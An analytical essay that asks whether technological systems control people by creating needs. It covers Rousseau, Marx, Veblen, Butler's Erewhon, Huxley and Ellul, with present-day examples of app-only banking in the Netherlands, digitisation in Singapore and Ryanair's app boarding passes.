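# Whether technological systems shape human behaviour by manufacturing needs and desires

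## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

According to an old and much disputed view, technology governs people less by force than by giving them new needs and then meeting them. People buy the device, open the app or learn the new procedure because they want to, and this sustains the arrangements that led them to want it. The sociologist Jacques Ellul, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse developed the best-known twentieth-century versions of this view, and critics of phone apps, recommendation algorithms and chatbots have since revived it. It can also be compared with a different fear, that artificial agents will pursue their own goals against human interests.

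The view bundles together four statements:

1. Technology changes what people want.
2. The wants it produces help the technological system to persist and grow.
3. This amounts to control over people, and not merely to influence on them.
4. It is a danger comparable with the danger from autonomous agents.

A reader can accept some of these statements and reject others. The car changed where people want to live, but that does not show that anything controls drivers. A technological system might also control people without changing what they want, if those who dislike a machine have no practical way to avoid it. A faint influence on billions of people could do more damage than tight control over a few, so the statement about danger does not depend on the statement about control. Only the statement that manufactured wants help the system grow depends on another, because it requires that technology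 produce some wants.

### Needs, wants and preferences

A need is something a person must have to avoid harm or to take part in ordinary life in their society. If only food, water and shelter counted as needs, a machine could hardly ever create one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the political philosopher David Miller separates basic needs, which people have in any society, from societal needs, which they have because of the particular society they live in. Food is a basic need, while literacy is a societal need in any technologically advanced country. Miller argues that this variation between societies does not weaken the moral force of societal needs.

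In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) argues that a person needs something when the expected quality of their life depends, in a certain way, on having it. Roughly, the test is how much worse the same life would go without it. This depends on what else is available. The same phone can be a luxury in a town with bank counters and coin-fed parking meters but a need in a town that has removed both.

A want, or desire, is a state that moves a person to seek something, whether or not going without it would harm them. People want plenty of things they do not need, and young children often refuse food they do need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists computers, internet access, television sets, refrigeration and central heating as things that people once regarded as wants and now widely regard as needs. Sceptics conclude from such changes that a need is only a desire whose satisfaction society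 has come to expect. One common reply separates a need from its satisfier, the particular thing that meets it. On this view, a compulsory payment app becomes the only satisfier of an existing need, because people had to pay for goods long before they had phones.

A preference is a ranking of options, usually inferred from what a person chooses. This inference is risky because choices also depend on the person's beliefs and the options available, and because people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which lottery ticket wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, but that most economists have not gone that far.

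Preferences can change because beliefs change or because values do. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities may drop the preference if they lose the belief, even though they still care about healthy teeth. Similarly, a customer who learns that her bank now approves payments only through its app may come to prefer owning a smartphone without any change in her values. Someone who starts to care about being reachable at every hour has changed more deeply. The claim that technology changes what people want is nearly a truism if it covers cases like the bank customer's, but it is much stronger if it means that technology changes people's values.

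### Systems, autonomy and agents

A technological system consists of machines together with the firms, methods, rules and habits that keep them in use. For phone payments, these include the handset, the bank and its app, the payment scheme, the shops that accept it, the law on proving one's identity, and the habit of reaching for the phone at the checkout. A manufactured need is a need or want that exists because of the same system that satisfies it. Such a need can be planned, or it can result from many separate decisions, none of them made to create it.

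Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to reflect on their desires and act on those they accept as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraint, while autonomy concerns the desires that move a person to act. Philosophers disagree about how to test whether a desire is someone's own. A person can also lack autonomy in only one part of life, as when some addicted smokers run the rest of their lives well but cannot control their smoking.

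In engineering, an autonomous agent is an artificial system that plans and acts towards goals without step-by-step human direction. Philosophers also use the term for people who govern themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) opens with "Autonomous agents are self-governing agents." An artificial agent can be autonomous in the engineering sense without being able to reflect on its desires, or without having any desires at all.

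### Five routes by which a need can arise

The smartphone illustrates five routes to a new need: dependence on infrastructure, imitation of others, advertising, habit or compulsion, and rising standards.

People come to depend on infrastructure when others make arrangements that assume everyone has it. A recent example is Wero, the European successor to iDEAL, the established Dutch way of paying online. *Geen app, geen toegang*, an investigation by the Dutch consumers' association Consumentenbond, reports that since October 2026 customers of the bank ING have been able to approve Wero payments only in the bank's mobile app. They could approve iDEAL payments with the ING Scanner, a small separate device that still works for other banking. ING says in a notice, quoted in Security.NL's *ING komt met informatie over verplicht gebruik van app voor Wero-betalingen*, that web shops are switching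 one by one and that iDEAL will disappear at the end of 2027.

Other services have also moved to apps and mobile devices. Triodos, a smaller bank, sells its fixed-term savings deposits only through its app. Access to some medical records requires a passport check that for now works only on a suitable phone or tablet; the Dutch interior ministry expects to offer it on computers in 2027. Parking machines are disappearing from the streets, so drivers increasingly need an app and an internet connection to pay.

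These services differ in how strictly they exclude people. Metro's *ING Scanner heeft moeite met iDEAL-vervanger Wero* (2026) reports that ING customers without the app can still pay by invoice, bank transfer or credit card where the shop allows it. The equivalent devices from Rabobank and ABN AMRO do work with Wero, so the need for a phone came from how ING connected to the new payment scheme, not from the scheme itself. Ryanair has moved boarding passes into its app, but Avaz's *Ryanair ukida papirne karte i prelazi na potpuno digitalni sistem* reports that passengers without a smartphone can still collect a paper pass at the airport if they have checked in on the website.

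The Business Times' *What happens when the digital option is the only one available?*, an article about Singapore, describes how an optional service becomes compulsory. People could queue at a counter or finish the same task online in five minutes, and most went online. Counters then closed and paper forms disappeared. Each success made the next service easier to move online, while whatever remained offline began to look expensive. Each customer's choice was reasonable, but together the choices removed an option that some of them would later miss.

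The requirement can extend from owning a phone to owning one that a service accepts. ID.nl's *Zelf kiezen hoe je bankiert?* explains that bank apps often stop working on phones that no longer receive updates. The Dutch bank ASN activates Wero with a Google security check that some privacy-focused versions of Android fail. The banks ING and bunq say they don't use that check.

Imitation can make people want a technology even when the alternatives to it are still available. A teenager sees classmates with a certain phone and wants one too, partly to be like them. If the classmates also arrange their weekends in a group chat, the teenager faces dependence as well, because a person without the phone misses the invitations. Imitation and dependence are easy to confuse from outside, but they call for different remedies. Inviting the teenager by some other means would end the exclusion but not the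 desire to be like the classmates.

Advertising is a deliberate attempt to produce a want. Phone makers advertise new models, and banks advertise the apps that run on them. ABN AMRO is one of the two banks whose customers can still manage entirely without a smartphone, but Consumentenbond found that it steers people who request a new card reader towards mobile banking by labelling it "most chosen" and "available immediately". The "most chosen" label is advertising that works through imitation. ING has offered €50 to customers who trade in the scanner for the app. This differs from advertising because a payment can change what people do without making them want the app for itself.

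Habit and compulsion work through repetition. Someone who has checked a phone at every idle moment for a year reaches for it without deciding to, sometimes without enjoying what they find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt allows that such a desire can create a genuine need if the person cannot get rid of it, as in addiction, because denying them its object then harms them. An ordinary habit that a person could drop with some effort would not qualify.

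Rising standards change what counts as normal for everyone, including people who pay no attention to their neighbours. Once most people carry a phone with maps, a camera and instant messaging, an employer may expect an answer within the hour and a friend may not give directions to the restaurant. A phone that met every expectation ten years ago then falls short, even though it still works.

The routes differ in what they produce. Imitation, advertising and habit usually create a want first, which rising standards can later turn into a need. Dependence on infrastructure can produce a need that nobody wants. One member of Consumentenbond's survey panel described obligation rather than desire, remarking that anyone who wants to keep taking part is almost obliged to get a smartphone.

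### What evidence each statement would require

To show that technology changes what people want, a study would have to compare people who received a technology with similar people who did not, and measure their wants separately from their choices. Wants need separate measurement because people can use a technology every day and still want to be able to stop, as Dutch banking suggests. According to Metro, 6.4 million of ING's roughly eight million private customers open its app daily, which could be taken as evidence that they want to bank by phone. Yet Consumentenbond's *Banken dringen steeds meer hun bankapps op aan klanten* (2026) reports that 86% of the 3,830 panel members surveyed wanted a full alternative to apps for important services. The panel consists mostly of people over 65 and does not represent ING's customers, but the share was just as high among members who handle digital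 devices well, and a clear majority of those aged 18 to 44 agreed.

If a good study found that smartphones had given people wants they would otherwise have lacked, it would settle the statement about wants but leave the other three open. Those concern what a want now does for the system, how hard it is to refuse, and whether it harms the person who has it, and each needs separate evidence. Almost everything people want beyond bodily comfort has a social origin. Children come to want to read because adults, schools and printed pages surround them, but few would say on that ground alone that publishers control readers or that literacy endangers them. An outside source also does not make a desire alien to the person who holds it, since the usual worry about autonomy concerns manipulative or distorting influences, not upbringing or company as such.

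For the statement about growth, the evidence would have to show that a want brings the system revenue, data or investment, or closes off a rival way of doing things, and that the system would be smaller without that want. Part of this is easy to observe. The fuller Chinese version of the Singapore article, The Business Times' *当数码化成为唯一选择，我们会面临什么？*, was written by the chief technology officer of the government's technology agency. It notes that firms save money online partly by shifting work and equipment costs to customers, who supply their own phones, network connections and electricity and do a surprising amount of technical support unpaid.

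But technology also produces wants that work against it, and these should be counted too. Cybernews' *Ryanair says you need to download its app to fly* reports that a developer who disliked Ryanair's app published a tool that extracts the boarding pass without it. Some people also object to compulsory bank apps, and a planned European Union regulation would prevent payment authentication from depending solely on a smartphone, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Měšec.cz's *Banky tlačí klienty do aplikací. EU chystá ochranu pro lidi bez smartphonu* reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 and that the European Parliament still had to give the text a second reading. It adds that the rule covers only authentication and does not guarantee that every banking service will work without an app.

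Control is stronger than influence. A poster influences people if it makes some of them slightly more likely to buy. Control means being able to bring about a particular result and keep doing so when people resist. Judging a claim of control therefore requires evidence of how often resistance succeeds and what people have to give up to resist. In Singapore, 64% of adult commuters were using SimplyGo, a newer fare system, by December 2023, and the transport authority planned to retire the older cards for adults. The older cards showed the fare and remaining balance at the gate, which SimplyGo could not do without slowing people down. After a public outcry, the government reversed the decision and committed an estimated S$40 million to keep the old system running until at least 2030. This successful refusal is evidence against total control in that case, but it is weak evidence of how refusals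 usually turn out, particularly when the people who object are few or scattered. ING's scanner, for example, handled fewer than 1% of the bank's iDEAL payments, according to ING.

A study of control would also have to say what the control acts on. ING's rule limits what customers can do but may leave their desires unchanged. Alexander van Deursen, a professor of digital inequality at the University of Twente, told Consumentenbond that because of a bank's decision, someone who pays independently one day can need another device or another person's help the next. That person has lost some freedom. To show a loss of personal autonomy as well, a study would need evidence about people's desires, for instance that they act on wants they reject on reflection, which a list of closed counters does not provide.

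The comparison with autonomous agents requires estimating, on the same scale for both dangers, how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, how many people it would reach and whether they could undo it. Some harms of dependence can already be counted. In Consumentenbond's survey, 23% of respondents had at some point been unable to arrange something because it required a smartphone. The Dutch central bank found in 2023 that 2.6 million people in the Netherlands could not do all their banking on their own, for reasons that include disability and difficulty with reading or technology. The gravest harms that people fear from autonomous agents have not happened, so estimates of them must rest more heavily on argument, experiments and smaller incidents. The two dangers can also overlap, because an artificial agent might pursue its goals by changing what people want. A fair comparison would have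 to count that harm only once.

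## Early accounts of inventions that create needs, 1755–1932

Writers were arguing that inventions create needs long before anyone tried to measure the effect. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau made an early version of this argument in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which he imagined how people might have moved from solitary life in the forest to a society of masters and servants.

### Conveniences that turn into needs

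In Rousseau's story, people who had huts, simple tools and few needs also had plenty of leisure, which they used to gather conveniences unknown to their parents. Rousseau calls this the first yoke that people unknowingly put on themselves. Habit took away most of the pleasure that the conveniences gave, but people came to need them, until "the lack of them became much crueler than the sweetness of possessing them".

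A person can therefore gain a little from each convenience they adopt and still end up more exposed to harm. Colton's test of need gives a different result once the habit has formed.

Rousseau also argues that nobody can enslave a man without first making him unable to do without someone else. A man driven from one tree in the forest can go to another. A captor would have to watch him day and night, since he could escape by going twenty paces into the woods. Once people have many wants that only others can supply, they can no longer leave so easily. Rousseau thinks this dependence binds the powerful too, since the rich need the services of the poor as much as the poor need their help.

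Yet he describes the age of huts, bows and fishing canoes as the happiest in human history, even though it produced the first conveniences. People who could build their own canoes might suffer without them, but they did not have to obey anybody to get them. He thinks things went wrong when people took up work that required many hands, above all metalworking and farming. Smiths needed others to grow food for them, and the farmers in turn wanted iron.

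Rousseau admits that he is choosing by conjecture among several ways this could have happened. But his remark about loss and possession does not depend on the prehistory, and could in principle be tested on living people. His step from need to servitude is less secure, because although needing someone makes domination possible, mutual need gives the weaker side something to bargain with.

### Producers and neighbours

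In the introduction to the *Grundrisse*, a set of notebooks he began in 1857, Karl Marx argues that production gives people an object to consume, shapes how they consume it and makes them desire it. He says that hunger satisfied by cooked meat eaten with a knife and fork is different from hunger satisfied by raw meat eaten with bare hands. Similarly, a work of art creates a public able to enjoy it. "Production thus creates the consumer," he writes. Consumption also influences production, because producers would have no purpose in producing without consumers.

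If Marx is right, we should expect technology to change what people want. But his argument applies to all production, including cooking and painting, so it cannot be used to show that anyone controls consumers.

Marx had made a harsher charge in the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, where he writes that under private property every person "speculates on creating a new need in another" in order to push the other into fresh sacrifices and a new dependence. He compares the producer to a pimp who stands between the customer and the customer's need, excites unhealthy appetites, waits for moments of weakness and then demands payment.

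Marx condemns the seller who creates a need to gain power over the buyer, but he does not object to new needs as such. He thinks a wealth of needs would enrich human nature under socialism, and he gives an example from his own time. Socialist workers in France first met to spread their ideas, but by meeting they acquired a need for one another's company, and company became a purpose in itself. Marx admires this need even though it too was manufactured, so for him the origin of a need does not settle whether it is bad.

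Marx thinks industry takes needs away as well as multiplying them. The economy that refines the appetites of the rich leaves workers in cellars where, he says, they lose even the need for fresh air. Sellers profit from this too. London's cellar dwellings brought in more rent than its palaces, and gin shops sold the poor a way to stupefy themselves. These examples show sellers exploiting needs of every kind, but Marx does not show how often they succeed in creating new ones.

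Marx wrote the Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts between April and August 1844, but they first appeared in print in 1932. That year Marcuse, who later developed the theory of false needs, called their publication a crucial event in the study of Marx.

Needs can also grow without a seller's efforts. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people accumulate goods mainly out of emulation, the wish to equal and then outdo others. Once property becomes the usual sign of success, people who own clearly less than their peers lose those peers' respect and, with it, some self-respect. Each new possession pleases its owners for a while, until they get used to the higher standard and start comparing themselves with people who own more.

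Rousseau had described something similar among his villagers, who danced around a large tree and began to want others to look at them. Veblen argues that efficient production might one day give everyone enough if people wanted only subsistence and comfort. But people also want to rank above one another, which production can never make possible for everyone, so a richer community goes on wanting more. This is one way wants could keep a productive system growing without anybody intending it.

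Veblen treats emulation as the main motive, though he allows for others, including comfort, security and power. He acknowledges that some religious people keep their self-respect although their neighbours despise them, but he says they are scarcely exceptions because they fall back on the approval of a supernatural witness. If these people do not count against his claim, it is hard to see what behaviour would.

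### Butler's "Book of the Machines"

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He suggests that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. Small watches, for example, descend from bulky clocks and may one day replace them. He predicts that people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he calls for the destruction of every machine. If this is impossible, he argues, people are already slaves and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". But being unable to give something up shows dependence, not necessarily slavery. People could not give up farming either, and few would say that wheat enslaves them, although Rousseau came close to saying so.

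Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator reaches a country that has banned most machinery. An expert on old machines tells him that, centuries earlier, a professor wrote a treatise arguing that machines would supplant the human race. The professor persuaded his compatriots to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The narrator translates parts of the treatise under the title "The Book of the Machines".

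The professor first argues that nobody can rule out a new kind of consciousness appearing in machines. Conscious creatures came from an earth that was once a hot, lifeless ball, though an observer at the time would have thought this impossible. Machines may have almost no consciousness now, but molluscs have little either, and machines are developing far faster than animals. The professor then argues that machines can have a reproductive system even though they need human help to reproduce, since red clover needs bumblebees and nobody concludes that it lacks one.

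He then considers the objection that machines exist only because they serve human wants. On this view, a steam engine is just a more economical horse, and people get rid of any machine that stops being useful, so machines will remain servants however clever they become.

The professor accepts that machines survive by being useful and argues that this is how they gain power: "they serve that they may rule". Animal species improve because animals compete and the weaker ones die. Machines cannot compete by themselves, so people compete for them. A manufacturer who scraps an old engine for a better one does well, while one who keeps the old engine falls behind and may be ruined. People thus select and improve machines while thinking only of their own profit. The professor writes as if the machines had arranged this, rewarding those who hasten their development and punishing those who neglect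 them.

The manufacturers might all agree to stop, but the professor thinks it is too late to do so without great suffering. Steam power has allowed the population to grow. If it suddenly disappeared, people would face anarchy rather than a return to life before steam, as though their numbers had doubled and their food supply had not. If they lost every tool and garment, and the knowledge to make more, he expects that they would die out within six weeks. He wants people to destroy every machine they can do without, and to do it soon, because delay will make the break more painful.

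The professor reports that many of his contemporaries do not see the need. They expect machines to treat people as people treat their domestic animals, with kindness and good food, because the machines will still need human servants. They also expect the change to come so gradually that the desires of people and machines will never clash. The professor is horrified, but he does not argue that these future people would be unhappy. He cannot bear the thought that anything should surpass the human race. His complaint is about human standing and self-rule, so evidence that people were content would not answer it.

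The treatise conflates two claims. The first is that machines rule through human preferences, because people who pursue profit and comfort maintain and improve them. This claim doesn't require machines to think. The second is that machines may become conscious and rule in their own right, which could happen whether or not people wanted them. The hope of kind treatment belongs to the second claim, since only something with a mind can be kind. Later writers who feared machine goals adopted a version of the second claim, though not all of them required machines to be conscious.

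The argument about competition is the stronger part, but it shows less about desire than it may seem to. The new engine changed what the manufacturer must do to stay in business, but he already wanted to stay in business. This pressure is strongest where rivals can drive one another out of business, and much weaker for a household that keeps an old clock.

### What Butler meant by it

Butler did not present the treatise as his own opinion. Its author comes from a country whose scholars study at Colleges of Unreason and often defend what they know to be untrue. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had developed it for fun and put it in the novel to show how plausible an absurd claim could look. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler defended Christianity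 by comparing it with the course of nature. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and regretted that reviewers had taken them for an attack on Darwin.

The theory Butler called absurd in the letter was that machines would supplant people and become a higher form of life. This is a good reason not to cite him as a prophet of conscious machines. It weakens the argument about dependence less, because whether a factory owner can afford to keep an old engine does not depend on that theory or on whether Butler was joking.

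A second Erewhonian writer in the novel replies to the professor that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. He argues that a man who digs with a spade has lengthened his forearm, and that people have no more reason to fear conquest by machines than by their own arms. Butler had tried out this view in an 1865 article, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. He described an umbrella as an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book as holding part of its owner's memory, and a railway train as a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once".

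The reply works well against the idea of machines as a rival species, but less well against dependence, since people also depend on their limbs and suffer when they lose one. Butler also writes in the 1865 article that inventions like the plough, the ship and the printing press "have made us what we are", so he accepts there that tools shape their users. A train also differs from a foot in that its passengers do not decide where it goes or whether it runs, and the company that does decide can withdraw it. ING's customers are in a similar position with their scanner.

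In Erewhon the professor's side won, after a civil war that is said to have killed half the population. The country then lived for centuries with its older tools. Within the story, at least, people could refuse the machines, though doing so caused about as much harm as the professor had predicted.

### Huxley's planners

In all these accounts, needs arise without an overall plan. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), by contrast, ten World Controllers govern a single state and decide in advance what its citizens will want.

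The state's nurseries use loud noises and electric shocks to make babies of the lower castes afraid of books and flowers. An official tells students that the state once taught these castes to love nature so that they would pay for transport to the countryside, but enjoying the landscape created no demand for manufactured goods. The state now teaches them to dislike nature and to love country sports that require elaborate equipment, so they pay for both the journey and the equipment. Recordings played to sleeping children teach them to throw old clothes away instead of mending them. Adults have easy sex, films that they can feel as well as see, and soma, a drug that brings happiness without a hangover.

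In Brave New World, Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, says that earlier rulers tried massacres and found that slower methods worked better. The charge that a system controls people is much stronger when someone plans it. Mond's state can match people's wants to what it intends to supply, check the result and correct it, whereas Marx's sellers compete for the same customers and can only hope that a new need will take hold. When a crowd riots, the police spray soma into the air and play a soothing recorded speech. The state sends the few who still do not fit in to live on islands.

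*Brave New World* is fiction, so it can show only that such a system is imaginable and how much power its planner would need. Mond's state produces its citizens in bottles and controls every year of their upbringing, while an advertiser reaches people who already have families and habits and who hear from rival advertisers.

Huxley's Controllers also restrict technology, holding back thousands of labour-saving inventions because an experiment with shorter working hours had led to unrest and higher consumption of soma. Butler's manufacturers could not have done this, since a rival who adopted the inventions would have ruined any manufacturer who held them back. Mond has no rivals, so he can use technology to govern people and still choose which technology to allow. Two decades later, Ellul argued in his work on technique that modern societies had lost the power to make that choice.

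## Ellul on technique and the fitting of people to it, 1954–1988

Butler's manufacturers had to adopt better engines or lose business to rivals who did. Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, argues that people now face the same pressure over methods of every kind, including those for running an office, teaching a child, policing a city or winning an election. He calls these methods together technique. Silviu Man (2008), in *Jacques Ellul, The Technological Society (note de lectura)*, gives the formal definition as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. Machines are only a small part of technique in this sense, which also includes things like railway timetables.

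The book attracted little notice in France. An American research centre took it up after Aldous Huxley recommended it, and an English edition followed in 1964. Ellul kept developing the theory until *The Technological Bluff* (1988). His technological society has no equivalent of Huxley's Controllers, because he thinks nobody plans it or is in charge of it.

### Six characteristics of technique

Ellul uses "automatism" to mean that people no longer really choose between methods. Once they have measured the results, they adopt the most efficient method, and their preferences can no more change this than make 3 greater than 4. He says that when surgeons become able to perform a previously impossible operation, performing it is not a matter of choice.

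Ellul uses "self-augmentation" to mean that technique grows without anyone deciding that it should, because each solution creates problems that require another technique. For example, households bought units that washed kitchen waste down the sink. The waste polluted the rivers, so engineers had to find ways to put oxygen back into the water to make it drinkable. Ellul states two laws of this growth. Technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, and it tends to be geometric because each new technique can combine with many existing ones.

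Monism is the claim that techniques form a single whole, so that people cannot keep the good uses and discard the bad. Ellul's example is the police. Everyone welcomes better ways of catching criminals, but to be sure of catching them, the police have to know what everybody is doing. By 1951 the French police had files showing whether they had ever suspected a person of anything, even if no legal proceedings had followed.

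Ellul claims that, historically, one technique has created the need for another. After the flying shuttle of 1733, weavers needed more yarn. The spinning jenny then supplied more yarn than they could use, until Cartwright's loom restored the balance. Rows of looms required factory organisation, factories required finance and transport, and the crowds who came to work in them required town planning and eventually cheap amusement.

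Universalism means technique spreads to every country and every activity. Ellul expected that in thirty years France would be what the United States already was, and that China would take perhaps eighty. Even composers had begun to make electronic music that needed no performer.

Autonomy means that technique develops according to its own requirements, not those of politics, economics or morality. When these requirements conflict with living things, people alter the living things. Ellul takes an example from Siegfried Giedion, a historian of mechanisation. Dough did not suit bakery machines, so manufacturers tried to change the bread. They succeeded only because the public's taste changed too.

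In the bread example, Ellul already claims that technology changes what people want. He treats this as an established technical fact, like the decline of wine in favour of Coca-Cola, but he gives no measurements of taste. People may have bought factory bread because it was cheap or because the local baker had closed, while still preferring the old loaf.

### How people come to need the cure

Most of Ellul's account of desire starts from discomfort. People whose bodies suit walking and muscular work now sit at a desk for eight hours, eat and sleep by the clock, and live among stone and asphalt. Attempts to relieve one strain can add another. Designers fitted office machines to their operators' bodies, which made the work less physically demanding but more mentally tiring. Ellul reports that operators' productivity fell markedly after only four years, and that the best age for the job seemed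 to be between sixteen and twenty-two.

Since it seemed impossible to change the techniques, specialists set about changing people. Ellul calls their methods human techniques. Progressive schools, for example, offer bright classrooms, understanding teachers and lessons that resemble play. He has no doubt that these schools make people happier and better balanced, but this worries him because such schooling "makes men happy in a milieu which normally would have made them unhappy".

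Vocational guidance fits young people to jobs. Ellul cites research by Pierre Naville showing that the aptitudes counsellors claimed to discover in children followed the labour market. Between 1932 and 1937, French counsellors steered young people away from overcrowded trades such as mechanics and textiles. They identified future metalworkers when metallurgy expanded from 1937 to 1939, and a great many future farmers in 1940. The number of children they advised rose from 60,000 in 1944 to 250,000 in 1950, and about three-quarters of parents followed the advice. Naville blamed capitalism, but Ellul thinks socialist planners do the same thing more thoroughly, looking for twelve-year-olds who can adapt to mining when a five-year plan requires miners.

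This history shows that counsellors responded to the demand for labour, but not that they changed what children wanted. A child could take sensible advice about where the jobs were and still long to do something else. Ellul seems to think the longing fades. He says that once young people have entered a trade, they can hardly go back and seldom want to.

Advertising aims more directly at desire. An advertiser has to get many people to do one simple thing, usually buy something, with a few words that compete with hundreds of other messages. Ellul argues that advertisers therefore tried to produce a reflex, while political persuaders were still trying to convince an educated elite. By his account, large firms had combined mass media with psychology by 1910, and governments learned the method from them.

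Ellul also claims that people come to need political propaganda. It assures them that they are right and gives them an enemy to blame, and neighbours who have heard the same message agree with them. He says that a person becomes addicted to this assurance "as to a drug". His evidence is that neuroses increased sharply in the United States after wartime propaganda stopped in 1945, and that Americans then turned to psychoanalysis for the comfort they had lost.

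But millions of Americans had also just been through a war. Ellul concedes that a similar rise in Germany may have other explanations. He also says neurosis and crime fell while the propaganda lasted, and he trusts the wartime statistics "because they fit so well with everything else we know". This is a poor reason, since the statistics are supposed to be evidence for the theory.

Ellul published a book on propaganda in 1962, and the subject remains central to how scholars present him. Elwell's *Technique and Control* (2026) devotes three of its nine chapters to it. One of them, *Effects on the Individual and Democracy*, separates the harm that propaganda does from the effects that the mass media have on personality even without propaganda. A test of the claim about addiction would need to make the same separation, because comparing people who own a radio with people who do not would mix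 the two effects.

Amusement differs from propaganda because the public asks for it. Ellul imagines an average man coming home from work that is clean, safe and pointless. If he thought about his life he would be terrified, so he goes to the cinema and for an hour or two becomes a hero. Butlin's holiday camps in Britain, which drew 400,000 people in 1947, offered the same escape for a fortnight. Each camp could take four thousand guests, and the staff kept them busy from seven in the morning until midnight so that, as Butlin explained, nobody was ever left to himself. Ellul marvels at "an organization which provides the antidote as it distills the poison".

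If Ellul is right, this need is fully manufactured, because the same system produces both the weariness and the relief from it. The relief also helps sustain the system by sending people back to work. To show this, he would have to find that people in highly mechanised jobs seek more escape than similar people in other jobs. The crowds at Butlin's are weak evidence, because many of the guests may just have wanted a cheap holiday after the war.

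A film director, a careers adviser and a factory psychologist each work on a small part of a person's life. None of them intends to remake anybody, and each can honestly claim to leave the rest of that life alone. Ellul compares them to projectors in a theatre that differ in colour and direction but light the same object, so that their combined effect is visible only on that object.

The comparison explains how harmless influences could add up without a plan, but influences can also cancel each other out. Ellul denies that rival propaganda cancels out. He says that a citizen hit by the neighbour on his right is not compensated by a blow from the neighbour on his left. He believes that all propaganda makes people easier to manipulate, whatever its message. If so, people who hear many opposing campaigns should be more suggestible than people who hear few, but he does not compare the two groups.

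### The satisfied assembly-line worker

Ellul brings these ideas together in a discussion of factory work. According to the polls he describes, people who start on an assembly line often feel uneasy and think of leaving or asking for a transfer. But they have to earn a living and are always at risk of unemployment, so they stay and force themselves to adjust. They then tell interviewers that they are satisfied and do not want to change jobs, and even the idea of a change can frighten them.

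Ellul concludes that impersonal work has worn away these workers' personalities, although the usual conclusion is that they are happy. In his view, they have lost their initiative and have come to need the work that harmed them so much. He compares them to a man who at first only reacted to propaganda and eventually could not think or feel without it.

The workers once wanted to leave, and the job itself made them want to stay. This is a good reason not to take reported satisfaction at face value. Pollsters who ask only about satisfaction cannot tell whether the workers would accept the new desire as their own if they thought about how they came to have it.

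But the same poll results could have other causes. The unhappiest workers may have quit before anyone questioned them, which would raise average satisfaction even if nobody's feelings had changed. Those who stayed may have made friends on the line or become good enough at the job to find it easy. A worker who fears change when jobs are scarce may only be prudent. Ellul says impartial psychological investigations support his reading, but he does not name them, and he acknowledges that the findings may not apply to all workers.

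Researchers could separate some of these explanations by following the same people from their first week, including those who left. They could then offer some of them more varied work at the same pay, with a guaranteed return to the line. Workers who had only been prudent would probably try the new work. Those who refused might have changed as Ellul describes, or they might just like the line. To tell which, the researchers could look at their lives outside the factory, because Ellul says adapted workers become unable to take risks in any area.

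Ted Lewis (2024), in *Excerpts from Ellul's "Human Techniques," The Technological Society (1954)*, describes the result of this adaptation as what Ellul calls "total integration", in which machines and people have adapted to each other and mass society runs without friction. On this view, if people stopped complaining, it would mean the system had succeeded completely, not that it was harmless.

### Objections and replies

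Ellul's theory seems hard to refute, because he treats both contentment and complaint as confirming it. He writes that modern man shows the damage when he is anxious and "even when he is happy". Roger Veillé, who had studied radio, suggested that Swedish stations broadcast less escapism because Swedes were freer. Ellul answers that Swedes had adapted so completely that they no longer needed to escape. To readers who protest that propaganda does not affect them, he replies that it works by leaving people the illusion of freedom.

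Automatism has a similar problem. Capitalist firms sometimes bought the patents on new machines and never used them. In 1933, buyers acquired and destroyed the machinery of England's largest glass factory. People seem to have rejected an efficient method in these cases, but Ellul takes them as a sign that technique will crush capitalism because capitalism obstructs it. When managers broke up industrial plants they had earlier concentrated for efficiency, he says they had merely found another point of view from which concentration was less efficient. If whatever people choose counts as the efficient method, automatism cannot be disproved and predicts nothing.

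The comparison with 3 and 4 works only if everyone agrees on what to measure. In Singapore's dispute over SimplyGo, which fare system was more efficient depended on whose costs and convenience counted, and public protest settled the dispute. Sociologists who study the social construction of technology have examined similar disputes since the 1980s.

Ellul also writes about technique as if it were a person who worships nothing, respects nothing and refuses to tolerate moral judgements. Yet he says that it "pursues no end, professed or unprofessed" and develops by cause and effect alone. Later in the same chapter he says that every technical means has an end of its own, which prevails over the ends that people propose for it.

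These statements are compatible only if the "end" is a metaphor. A method can suit some purposes better than others, so that people who adopt it drift towards those purposes. A school that buys machine-marked tests, for instance, may start teaching what those tests can measure. The tests have no aims, and the teachers and officials make all the decisions. Read this way, the claim is plausible, but it no longer implies that nobody could decide otherwise.

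The word technique adds to the difficulty because it covers both individual means to ends and an all-encompassing system, as Greenhalgh (2025) explains in *Ellulian Provocations for Educational Technology and Higher Education*. Evidence that one method displaced another is easy to find, but it does not show that the whole system is beyond anyone's control. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in his foreword to the English edition of Ellul's book, praised its system of thought but noted that Ellul used historical evidence more sparingly, and with less assurance, than the historian Lewis Mumford. The translator mentioned other writers who felt that societies usually refuse to go to the extremes Ellul's analysis reaches.

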